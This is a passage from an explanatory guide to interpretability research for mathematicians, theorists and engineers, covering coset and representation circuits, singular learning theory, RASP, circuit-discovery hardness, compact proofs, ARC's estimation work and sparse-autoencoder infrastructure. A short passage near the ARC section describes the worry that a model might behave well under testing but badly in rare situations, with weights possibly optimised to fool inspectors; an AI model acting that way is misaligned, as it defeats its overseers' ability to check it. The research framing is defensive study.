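One measurement fitted less well. In the neurons that Chughtai and colleagues assigned to the standard representation, ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance. Most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately, and 12.1% matched none of the three. They thought this remainder might be a side effect of multiplying with a single ReLU, but didn't work out how the neurons multiplied the matrices.

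### Multiplying permutations with cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, of the 120 shuffles, the 24 that don't move the card in position 5 form a subgroup. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

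Their example neuron checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5, and adds two inputs. The first is minus the value of the position where the first shuffle puts card 5. The second is the value of the position from which the second shuffle takes the card for position 1. If the two positions are the same, the inputs cancel, and card 5 ends up in position 1.

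Suppose the first shuffle moves card 5 to position 2, which gives −2. If the second shuffle moves the card in position 2 to position 1, it gives +2 and the sum is zero. If it leaves the card in position 1 where it is, it gives +4 and the sum is 2, so the neuron fires and the network can rule out every answer that puts card 5 in position 1. If it moves the card in position 3 to position 1, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Other neurons with the signs reversed have to detect those cases.

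Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Over 99% of the neurons had inputs that clustered by the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons didn't change accuracy in 126 of the S₅ networks, and the remaining two still scored 98% and 99%.

Stander and colleagues also tested predictions. If the neurons depend on whether two inputs cancel, reversing the signs of both should do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because negative sums would no longer be set to zero, and the average loss did fall from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

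### Why both explanations fitted the scores

A researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether a network multiplies matrices or compares card positions. Suppose a network gives each candidate shuffle one point for every card it puts in the right position. The correct shuffle gets 5 points, one that differs from it by a single swap gets 3, and one that puts every card in the wrong position gets 0.

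In the standard representation of S₅, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus 1. The representation algorithm would therefore give those three candidates scores of 4, 2 and −1. Each score is one lower than the number of cards left in place, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the network's predictions. A perfect correlation with the traces would be no evidence that the network had multiplied any matrices.

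Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both explanations were incomplete. The representation account didn't explain how the ReLUs did the multiplication. The coset account didn't specify which numbers the neurons should use, because many choices cancel in the right cases, and it was similarly vague about the output weights.

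The missing structure was a set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely rearrange. For the standard representation, this set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one per card. In the simplest version of the circuit there is one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, or equivalently for each card j and each final position i. Its output is

ReLU[v(p) − v(q)],

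where q is the position to which the first shuffle moves card j, and p is the position from which the second shuffle fills position i. The five numbers v(1) to v(5) are the same for all 25 neurons. When a neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that moves card j to position i, compared with the other answers.

This is exact enough to prove that the circuit works. The correct answer moves each card j to some position i, and p and q are equal for those pairs, so none of the neurons that could lower its score fires. A wrong answer also has five neurons that could lower its score, one for each card. Across these five, the differences v(p) − v(q) add up to zero, since p and q each run through all five positions. If the five values of v are all different, some of the differences aren't zero, so at least one is positive. The neuron for that difference fires, so the wrong answer scores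 lower than the correct one.

Wu and colleagues showed that this structure combines the two earlier observations, because a neuron's input that depends on a single irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets must come from such a set of vectors. The structure also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but these two have the same number. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

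Wu and colleagues tested the coset account and their own by using each to compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the minimum from the coset account was never above 0%. The minimum from their own account was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. When they inspected the others, they found that many differed from the proposed circuit. In some, for example, the five numbers weren't the same for every neuron, so the proof above doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all 100 had both properties reported in the earlier papers.

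Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew didn't fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly. The 0% guarantees don't refute it, because Wu and colleagues may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned an informal explanation into a calculation.

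Elegance was a useful but unreliable guide. Representation theory led researchers to the right parts of the weights, and the final explanation still uses it. The mistake was to treat an elegant algorithm with matching scores as an account of what the neurons did. The first explanation has kept its appeal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to other mathematicians, presents the representation algorithm as the one that trained networks implement and doesn't mention the dispute.

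Nobody can yet predict which representations a particular network will learn. They vary with the random starting weights, and Levine lists the probability of learning each one as an open problem. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) is an attempt to explain why training produces irreducible representations at all, for any finite group.

### Singular learning theory

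Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to study which solution a learning system tends to learn. Classical statistics usually assumes that one setting of a model's parameters fits the data best. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function. For example, if a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values. The best settings then form curves and surfaces, which may cross at singular points, and the classical formulas fail.

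Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory, showed that a number called the learning coefficient, λ, replaces the usual count of parameters. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For a single parameter with loss w², these settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For two parameters with loss a² + b², they form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. But a loss of a²b² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and λ is only 1/2, so by this measure the model is no more complex than the one with a single parameter.

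Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learning, which keeps every setting and weights it by its prior probability and how well it fits the data. The total weight of the settings around a solution is e^(−F), where F, the free energy, is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. The second term comes from the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best, because only those keep much weight after n examples. That volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

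Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 5 higher. Its better fit lowers F by 0.01n, while its complexity raises F by 5 log n. With 1,000 examples, these amounts are 10 and about 34.5, so the simple solution has far more weight. With 10,000, they are 100 and about 46, so the complex solution has far more weight. The amounts are equal when n = 500 log n, at about n = 4,170. A learner could therefore switch from one algorithm to another as its data grows, as the toy model of superposition switched between arrangements when their loss curves crossed.

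When two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ this way to determine which of several equally good algorithms is favoured.

### Measuring λ in transformers

Mathematicians can calculate λ by hand for small models, but for a transformer researchers have to estimate it. They start from the trained weights w*, add random noise while letting the loss pull the weights back, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate given in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is

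λ̂ = nβ(average loss nearby − loss at w*),

where β controls how strongly the loss limits the random movement. A common choice is β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is then about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. If many directions make no difference to the loss, the noise does little harm and the estimate is low.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) summarises the experiments on transformers. In small transformers, changes in the estimate of λ during training mark distinct stages of learning. In models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, estimating λ for selected weights separated attention heads with different roles. Researchers have since applied the estimate and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion.

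But at this scale, researchers had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against, and no reference for how far the random noise should move the weights. They also hadn't distinguished the estimate from Fisher information, an older measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. If Fisher information gives the same results, the new theory adds less than it seems to.

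Another objection, to the theory itself, is that Watanabe's theorem describes Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a path to one setting and may never reach the solution with the lowest F. Levine calls the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a central open question.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who has worked on estimating λ, raises another problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows while the network stays the same size, and it needs directions in which the loss is exactly flat. If the loss is a² + 0.000001b², for example, then with far fewer than a million examples b seems to make no difference and λ appears to be 1/2. With far more, the slight slope matters and λ is 1. The theorem gives λ = 1, but someone with 10,000 examples would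 measure something close to 1/2.

Real networks have many parameters and few exactly flat directions. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Vaintrob therefore thinks the argument that the theory is mathematically correct is "true but boring" for realistic models. But he admires the experiments, which he thinks measure useful physical quantities, such as heat capacity, whether or not the singularities explain them.

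Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) denies that the theory explains why neural networks generalise to new data. λ depends on how a model's parameters encode its functions, and Skalse constructed a model in which the theory ranks an intuitively less plausible polynomial as simpler. In the discussion below the post, a defender replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The defender accepted that some introductions had given readers the wrong impression, and thought the theory was more useful for studying how structure emerges during training, a use Skalse agreed with.

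For an interpretability team, λ is probably most useful for deciding when to inspect a network. A sudden change in λ during training suggests that something has formed, but a single number can't show whether the network is comparing card positions or multiplying matrices. It isn't known whether low λ favours algorithms that people can understand. Levine poses this as an open problem for a small modular addition network, where a counterexample would show that a geometrically simple solution can still be hard to understand.

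### Elegant problems and late experiments

At the end of the invitation, Levine encourages mathematicians to choose a problem whose language "already feels like home" and reduce it to the simplest interesting case. This is a sensible way to begin, and Levine gives enough context for each problem that someone new to AI safety can follow it. But it leads people to problems that existing mathematics can already describe. Finite groups are attractive because their theory is so complete, and hardly anything a language model does has a theory like that. Levine asks readers to consider which theorems deserve the effort. A mathematician who moves into interpretability should be able to say what a researcher working on a large model would do differently if a particular theorem were true.

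Mathematicians may also put off experiments until they have settled the definitions. Proofs require this because a vague definition can ruin everything that follows, but in interpretability the right definition often comes from the experiment. Chughtai and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to define "feature" in a satisfying way, and carried on without a general definition. Stander and colleagues began to suspect that cosets were involved after they plotted the inputs to one neuron and saw only a few distinct values.

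Wu and colleagues worked in a similar order. They fitted a matrix to each neuron's weights, guessed a relationship between the matrices from earlier work on modular addition, and checked it numerically. They then noticed that two vectors almost entirely determined each matrix, clustered those vectors with a standard algorithm, and found that the group's elements rearranged the cluster centres. They had to invent a name for these sets of vectors, so nobody could have started by looking for one in the network. Nanda and Smith advise people who know the basics to start writing code and deal with practical problems as they arise, rather than trying to perfect their understanding of the concepts first.

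A third error is to prove something about an idealised network and report it as a discovery about a trained one. Levine separates the theorem that the representation algorithm gives correct answers from the question of whether a trained network uses it, which only an experiment can answer. Levine also describes a theorem that the weights of certain networks must form irreducible representations. It assumes that the network's output stays exactly the same when a group element shifts its input, and that the function the network computes almost completely determines its weights. Someone who applies the theorem to a trained network has to check both assumptions and measure how far the network departs from them.

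This error is easy to miss because the proof may be correct. In Wu and colleagues' test of the coset account, the idealised networks scored the right answers higher than the wrong ones. But the real networks' scores could differ from these by more than that margin, so the result guaranteed nothing about the real networks.

AI may make proofs more plentiful than good judgement about which ones matter. Levine reports that in July 2026, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night, and a second model, GPT 5.6 Sol, checked them for clarity and relevance. In the process, Sol found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about programs that can read each other's source code, and Andrew Critch, the theorem's author, corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

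## Limits and guarantees: coming from theoretical computer science

Like mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists favor proofs, but they mostly prove things about computation. They ask what a particular kind of machine can compute, how long a problem takes to solve, and what a procedure guarantees about its answer. In interpretability, someone with this training will want to know what a transformer can compute, how hard it is to find an explanation of one, and what that explanation would have to guarantee.

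### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with the tokens of a sequence and their positions. It can apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP does. It can also "select" which positions each position reads from and "aggregate" the values there by averaging them. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. The program handles all positions in parallel and can't run a loop whose number of steps grows with the length of the input.

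To reverse STOP into POTS, a program first needs the word's length. Each position can attend to the whole word and average a value that is 1 at the first letter and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/4, so the length is 4. If positions are numbered from 0, position i then copies the letter at position 4 − 1 − i, so position 0 gets the P. The copying step depends on the length, so the program takes two layers with one head in each.

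Anyone can count the layers and heads that a RASP program needs in this way. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks and found that these counts helped predict how large a network had to be to succeed. They also used RASP to find limits on some kinds of transformer that use less computation. For example, sorting n items by comparing them takes on the order of n log n comparisons. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, which is about n² comparisons and more than enough. If each token were compared with only ten others, a layer would make 10n comparisons, and no fixed number of layers could make enough comparisons to sort lists of every length.

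*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) points out that RASP allows functions that a transformer can represent but not easily learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a restricted version, RASP-L, to describe what transformers learn easily. It conjectures that a transformer trained on short sequences will generalize to longer ones if the task has a simple RASP-L program.

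A network that learns a task may not use the program a person would write for it. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those in their RASP programs, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied. For reversal, the pattern matched only partly. A RASP program is therefore a good hypothesis about a trained network, but a researcher still has to test it.

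### Networks with known answers

Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts selections into attention matrices, implements functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables, and approximates continuous functions to a chosen accuracy. The result is a working transformer whose algorithm is known in advance.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because we already know how they work. In a network compiled to reverse a string of letters, one head helps to count the letters and a later head copies them. If a circuit-finding tool leaves out the counting head, the tool is wrong. With an ordinary language model, nobody could be sure whether the tool had failed or the model worked in some unexpected way.

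Success on a compiled network is weaker evidence than failure, because a tool may rely on the compiled weights being tidy. A trained network may be less tidy, for example because it stores its variables in superposition. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled models have limited realism and that researchers will probably never compile a full language model. Another approach is to train a restricted transformer and convert it into a readable program. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), such transformers struggle with long inputs and with finding concise programs.

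### How hard it is to find a circuit

GPT-2 Small, an older language model that researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each of the 144 heads is either in a circuit or not, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. There are more than 10²⁴⁹ ways to order 144 names, but a computer can sort them in an instant because it doesn't have to try every order. A theorist would ask whether circuit discovery has a similar shortcut.

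In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this question for MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate part. In one version, the algorithm receives a network, an input and a number u. It must find a set of at most u neurons that, run alone, gives the network's output on that input, or report that no such set exists.

Finding the smallest circuit in a network has been proved NP-hard. In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give efficient algorithms for thousands of others, including many scheduling and logic problems for which nobody has found one. The circuit problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be guaranteed close to the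 smallest size.

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it fails on no input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and then fail on other data.

An easier task is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose we put a network's 1,000 neurons in order and remove them one at a time. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so some single removal must break it. A binary search can find such a removal in about 10 tests. The neurons left just before it form a working circuit, and the neuron removed next is essential to that circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal, because many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

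Many automated methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example where this stops too early. One component of a circuit outputs the bit x₂ and two others each output the bit x₁. The circuit combines the three outputs by exclusive or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the answer is x₂. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, so the method keeps all three, even though removing both copies of x₁ together would leave the answer unchanged.

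### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, we shouldn't expect an efficient algorithm that solves it for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult logic puzzle. The problem may be much easier for the networks that engineers train.

Satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Modern solvers still work reasonably well on many practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several single-input circuit problems can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, so researchers could try those solvers on networks. They don't expect this approach to work for the every-input version of the small-circuit problem, which is in a harder class.

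Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They are less hopeful that trained networks have a convenient structure, because automated methods often give conflicting results and miss what matters outside the test data. This evidence is weaker than their theorems, since improved methods might do better on the same networks. People can also find circuits without a general search. For example, researchers found the repeated-sequence circuit without considering every subset of heads.

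The theorems are most useful for judging claims about what a tool can do. If a company advertised a fast tool that always finds the smallest circuit in any network, a theorist would know to doubt the claim without running the tool.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network should make it easier to prove that the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The transformers had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

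The team first worked out how the transformers did this. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The team used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to carry it out.

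| Proof | What it checks | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 16.8 million possible lists | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Simpler lists that stand in for the rest | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | Groups of those lists, using the worst case in each | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages. To cover the list 30, 10, 50, 20, it checks less varied lists made from the same numbers, such as 30, 30, 50, 20 and 10, 10, 50, 20. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The shorter proof relies on the head mostly ignoring numbers well below the maximum. It considers those small numbers together and assumes the most harmful one is present. If that could cause a mistake, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, even if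 the model gets most of it right.

Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model and usually gave weaker guarantees. But proofs of about the same length could guarantee anything from almost 0% to 70%, depending on how carefully they handled the parts that the explanation left out. Some proofs summarised the head's attention by a single direction, the size of the number. These gave higher guarantees for models that the summary fitted better, so a guarantee can also measure the quality of an explanation.

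The main obstacle was error with no apparent structure. The attention pattern depends on a product of several matrices, and the team tried replacing each matrix with a simpler version. Each replacement introduced a small error. Together these errors did little damage, but the team couldn't show why they didn't add up, so the proof had to assume the most harmful combination, which made its guarantee worthless.

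If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 100 in size, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10,000. A proof that can't rule out the second case has to allow for a sum of that size. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, which would make proofs about deep networks very difficult.

Other researchers have used proofs of this kind on networks that do modular addition and on the permutation networks in the previous section. Hadad and colleagues prove narrower results about circuits in small image classifiers. They use existing verification software to check that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output throughout a small neighbourhood of each image.

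On a standard set of small photographs, the usual method took about a quarter of a second to find a circuit, but only 46.5% of its circuits met this requirement. The provable method took about 50 minutes per circuit. All of its circuits met the requirement, and they averaged 19 image filters, compared with 16 for the usual method. These results are a good reason to distrust a circuit tested on only a few inputs. But the verification software doesn't yet work on the largest models.

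### Arguments that allow for exceptions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the work by Gross and colleagues. ARC's own approach uses heuristic arguments, which lack the certainty of a proof. They estimate a quantity by treating things as independent until someone points out a connection.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector will report a catastrophe for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million. The estimate would have to change if someone showed that the conditions tend to occur together, whereas a correct proof never has to be revised. But a heuristic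 argument can treat 10,000 unexplained errors as random, which Gross and colleagues couldn't do in their proofs.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and we estimate from a rough argument that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until someone gave a reason to expect 1 from the other combinations too.

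This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but ARC is worried about models that behave well when tested and badly in some rare situation. Good behaviour on the tested inputs is poor evidence of how those models will behave in that situation.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it, not a person.

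### Random networks and tiny trained ones

ARC's best result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the previous layer.

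For a single neuron this is simple. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after a ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network the calculation is only approximate, because neurons in the same layer are correlated and their inputs stop following a bell curve. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which include averages, covariances, and higher-order measures of how the distribution differs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes longer.

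With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was especially good at estimating rare outputs. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. According to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve on these methods, they break down in deeper networks. They also rely on the weights being random. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and the method has no way to identify which ones to track.

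ARC has had to start much smaller with trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied most, a model takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The simplest of these models that ARC analysed has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. ARC showed from the weights that the model compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the two numbers fall in. In the regions where a mistake is possible, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured error rate.

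ARC also uses a method called surprise accounting to test whether such an explanation is complete. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise. ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the parameters and made four comparisons between coefficients. It also found two near-equalities between coefficients, each to within one part in 2,048, which add 11 bits each and bring the total to 40. ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thought it plausible that the explanation met this standard, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal.

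ARC believes it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't turn what it knew into an estimate of that model's accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

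### Where a theorist's habits mislead

Theorists learn to plan for the worst case, as if an opponent had chosen the input, but usually nobody has designed a trained network to be hard to analyze. Someone who gives up on circuit discovery because it is NP-hard, or rejects an explanation because the only provable guarantee is 0%, has drawn a conclusion about real networks without examining any. A reader can recognize this error by checking whether the argument would apply equally well to a network designed to be confusing.

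But the habit is more reasonable if the model itself might be deceptive. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers, distinguishes between a model's weights and the data it reads. Training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised nature in this way. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, examining the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch training instead and record structure as it forms. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, in which case this precaution may be unnecessary.

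A precise definition can also miss what people want from an explanation. If a network outputs "yes" for a particular image, a circuit that outputs "yes" for every image would satisfy the single-input definition that Adolfi and colleagues use, but would explain nothing. ARC's definition treats an explanation as a way of estimating how well a model performs, so someone who asked why a model had lied might learn only how often it lies. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

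Even the formal parts can rest on an informal idea. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But the principle requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", and *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC has no clear definition of that term.

The third error is to keep proving results about convenient systems without ever moving on to a trained model. Random MLPs with Gaussian inputs are a sensible place to start, but people's messages to a chatbot don't follow any distribution we can write down. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC has spent very little time on this problem. A theorist should be able to name the trained network they will try next and say what result would count against the theory. ARC has partly done so by challenging other researchers to estimate the accuracy of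 its 432-parameter model as efficiently as sampling does.

That model is also a good argument for formal definitions. ARC could describe several neurons and had built a more accurate model from the same idea, which many readers would have accepted as a success. It had to report a failure because it had already said what a full explanation must achieve. Google DeepMind's team had no such standard for its sparse autoencoders. ARC also credits its result on random networks to the decision to compete with sampling. The basic method dated from 2022, but the details that made it accurate came only after ARC had a baseline to beat.

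### Theorists who made the move

Federico Adolfi came to circuit discovery through cognitive science. Adolfi's doctoral thesis at Bristol applied theoretical computer science to that field, and *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already made a similar hardness argument about explaining minds through their neural circuits. The later paper on artificial networks took the same approach but needed new definitions, because the earlier work had treated brains as abstract graphs. This is fairly direct evidence that a theorist's methods can transfer, although the later paper showed which problems are hard and did not explain any particular network.

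Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes its research as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months. He also says that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods, and he now thinks it should make up most work on alignment.

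ARC is unusual among employers in looking for this training specifically. It has advertised for researchers with a theoretical background, and in its listing with MATS it asks for strong mathematics and "mathematical maturity". But it is one small organisation, and its needs are changing. In 2026 Christiano was looking for an engineer to help automate ARC's research, because language models could do a growing share of its technical work.

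## Building tools and debugging: coming from software engineering

Software engineers build the systems that interpretability researchers use to run experiments on large models, and they often find out why a result is wrong. Early work needed little engineering; the toy model of superposition, for example, runs on a laptop. But by 2024, Anthropic's team had extracted tens of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and expected engineering to become a major bottleneck. In a blog post for engineers, Anthropic described two of the problems it had met. The post was meant to recruit, so it naturally features interesting problems, but it gives enough detail for readers to check how the solutions work.

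### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so their activations have a lot in common. A sparse autoencoder given them in order might train on a chess manual for one stretch and a cookbook for the next, and each would skew the dictionary towards its own subject. Anthropic shuffles the activations so that the autoencoder doesn't learn patterns that come only from their order.

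At first the data fit on one GPU, so shuffling it was trivial. When the data outgrew that, the team wrote a quick replacement that chose a random order for the whole dataset and split the work among K jobs. Each job read all the data and wrote its 1/K of the new order to disk.

By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 paper on a small transformer, the team had 100 billion activation vectors of about 1 KB each, or 100 TB. A job reading one gigabyte per second would need about 28 hours to read them all. Adding jobs doesn't help, because each one also has to read all the data. Shuffling took hours at first and later took days.

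The team then extended a method from another company's engineering blog, in which each job reads only its own share. Suppose a job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes its output as 100 files of 1 GB. For 100 TB, the method takes three passes:

1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it and divide it among 100 files. All the files numbered 1 together hold 1 TB, which will become the first hundredth of the final order. The files numbered 2 will become the next hundredth, and so on.
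2. Each 1 TB group is still too big for memory, so ten jobs do the same thing to it. This leaves groups of 10 GB.
3. A single job loads each 10 GB group, shuffles it in memory and writes it out.

Each extra pass multiplies the capacity by 100. One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1,000 TB. For the 100 TB dataset, the jobs read 300 TB in total. With the same memory, the older method would have needed 1,000 jobs and read 100,000 TB.

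The new order isn't perfectly random, because every 1 TB group gets exactly 1 GB from each of the thousand jobs, whereas in a truly random order the amounts would vary slightly. This hardly matters for training, and although Anthropic says better and faster methods certainly exist, the team no longer has to think about shuffling.

An experienced engineer would recognise this as a standard computer science problem and look for a published solution, while a physicist or neuroscientist might not know that one existed.

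### Finding examples for millions of features

Anthropic's team searched 100 million tokens for example texts it could use to label each feature. With 10 million features, a full table of activations would have a million billion entries, far too many to store.

The team therefore divided the tokens and the features into slices. Each job processed one slice of tokens and one slice of features. For every feature, it kept the K tokens with the highest activations, plus ten times as many chosen at random from those that activated the feature. The random tokens show how the feature behaves below its peak, as the lower parts of a neuroscientist's tuning curve do for a neuron.

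Other jobs then combined the results for each feature. This works for the highest activations, because a token in the top 20 overall must also be in the top 20 of its own slice. Random examples are easier to get wrong. Suppose a feature is active on 200 tokens in one slice and 20,000 in another, and each job keeps 200 at random. If the next job drew equally from the two lists, each token in the smaller group would be 100 times as likely to appear as each token in the larger one. The examples would still look plausible, so readers wouldn't suspect a mistake.

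The last step was to calculate how strongly each feature responded to the tokens around its examples. At first, each job handled a group of features and had to load the activations for their examples, which were scattered across the whole dataset. The team fixed this by adding a pass in which each job reads one slice of the data and saves the activations needed for each group of features in a separate file. A later job can then load one group's files directly. The shuffle also works by reading data in the order it is stored and sorting it into piles for the next job.

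### Looking inside models that need several GPUs

A researcher can examine a small model in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The usual method is to attach a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can record or change the activations there. Hooks become awkward to use when a model is too large for one computer, because its activations are spread over several.

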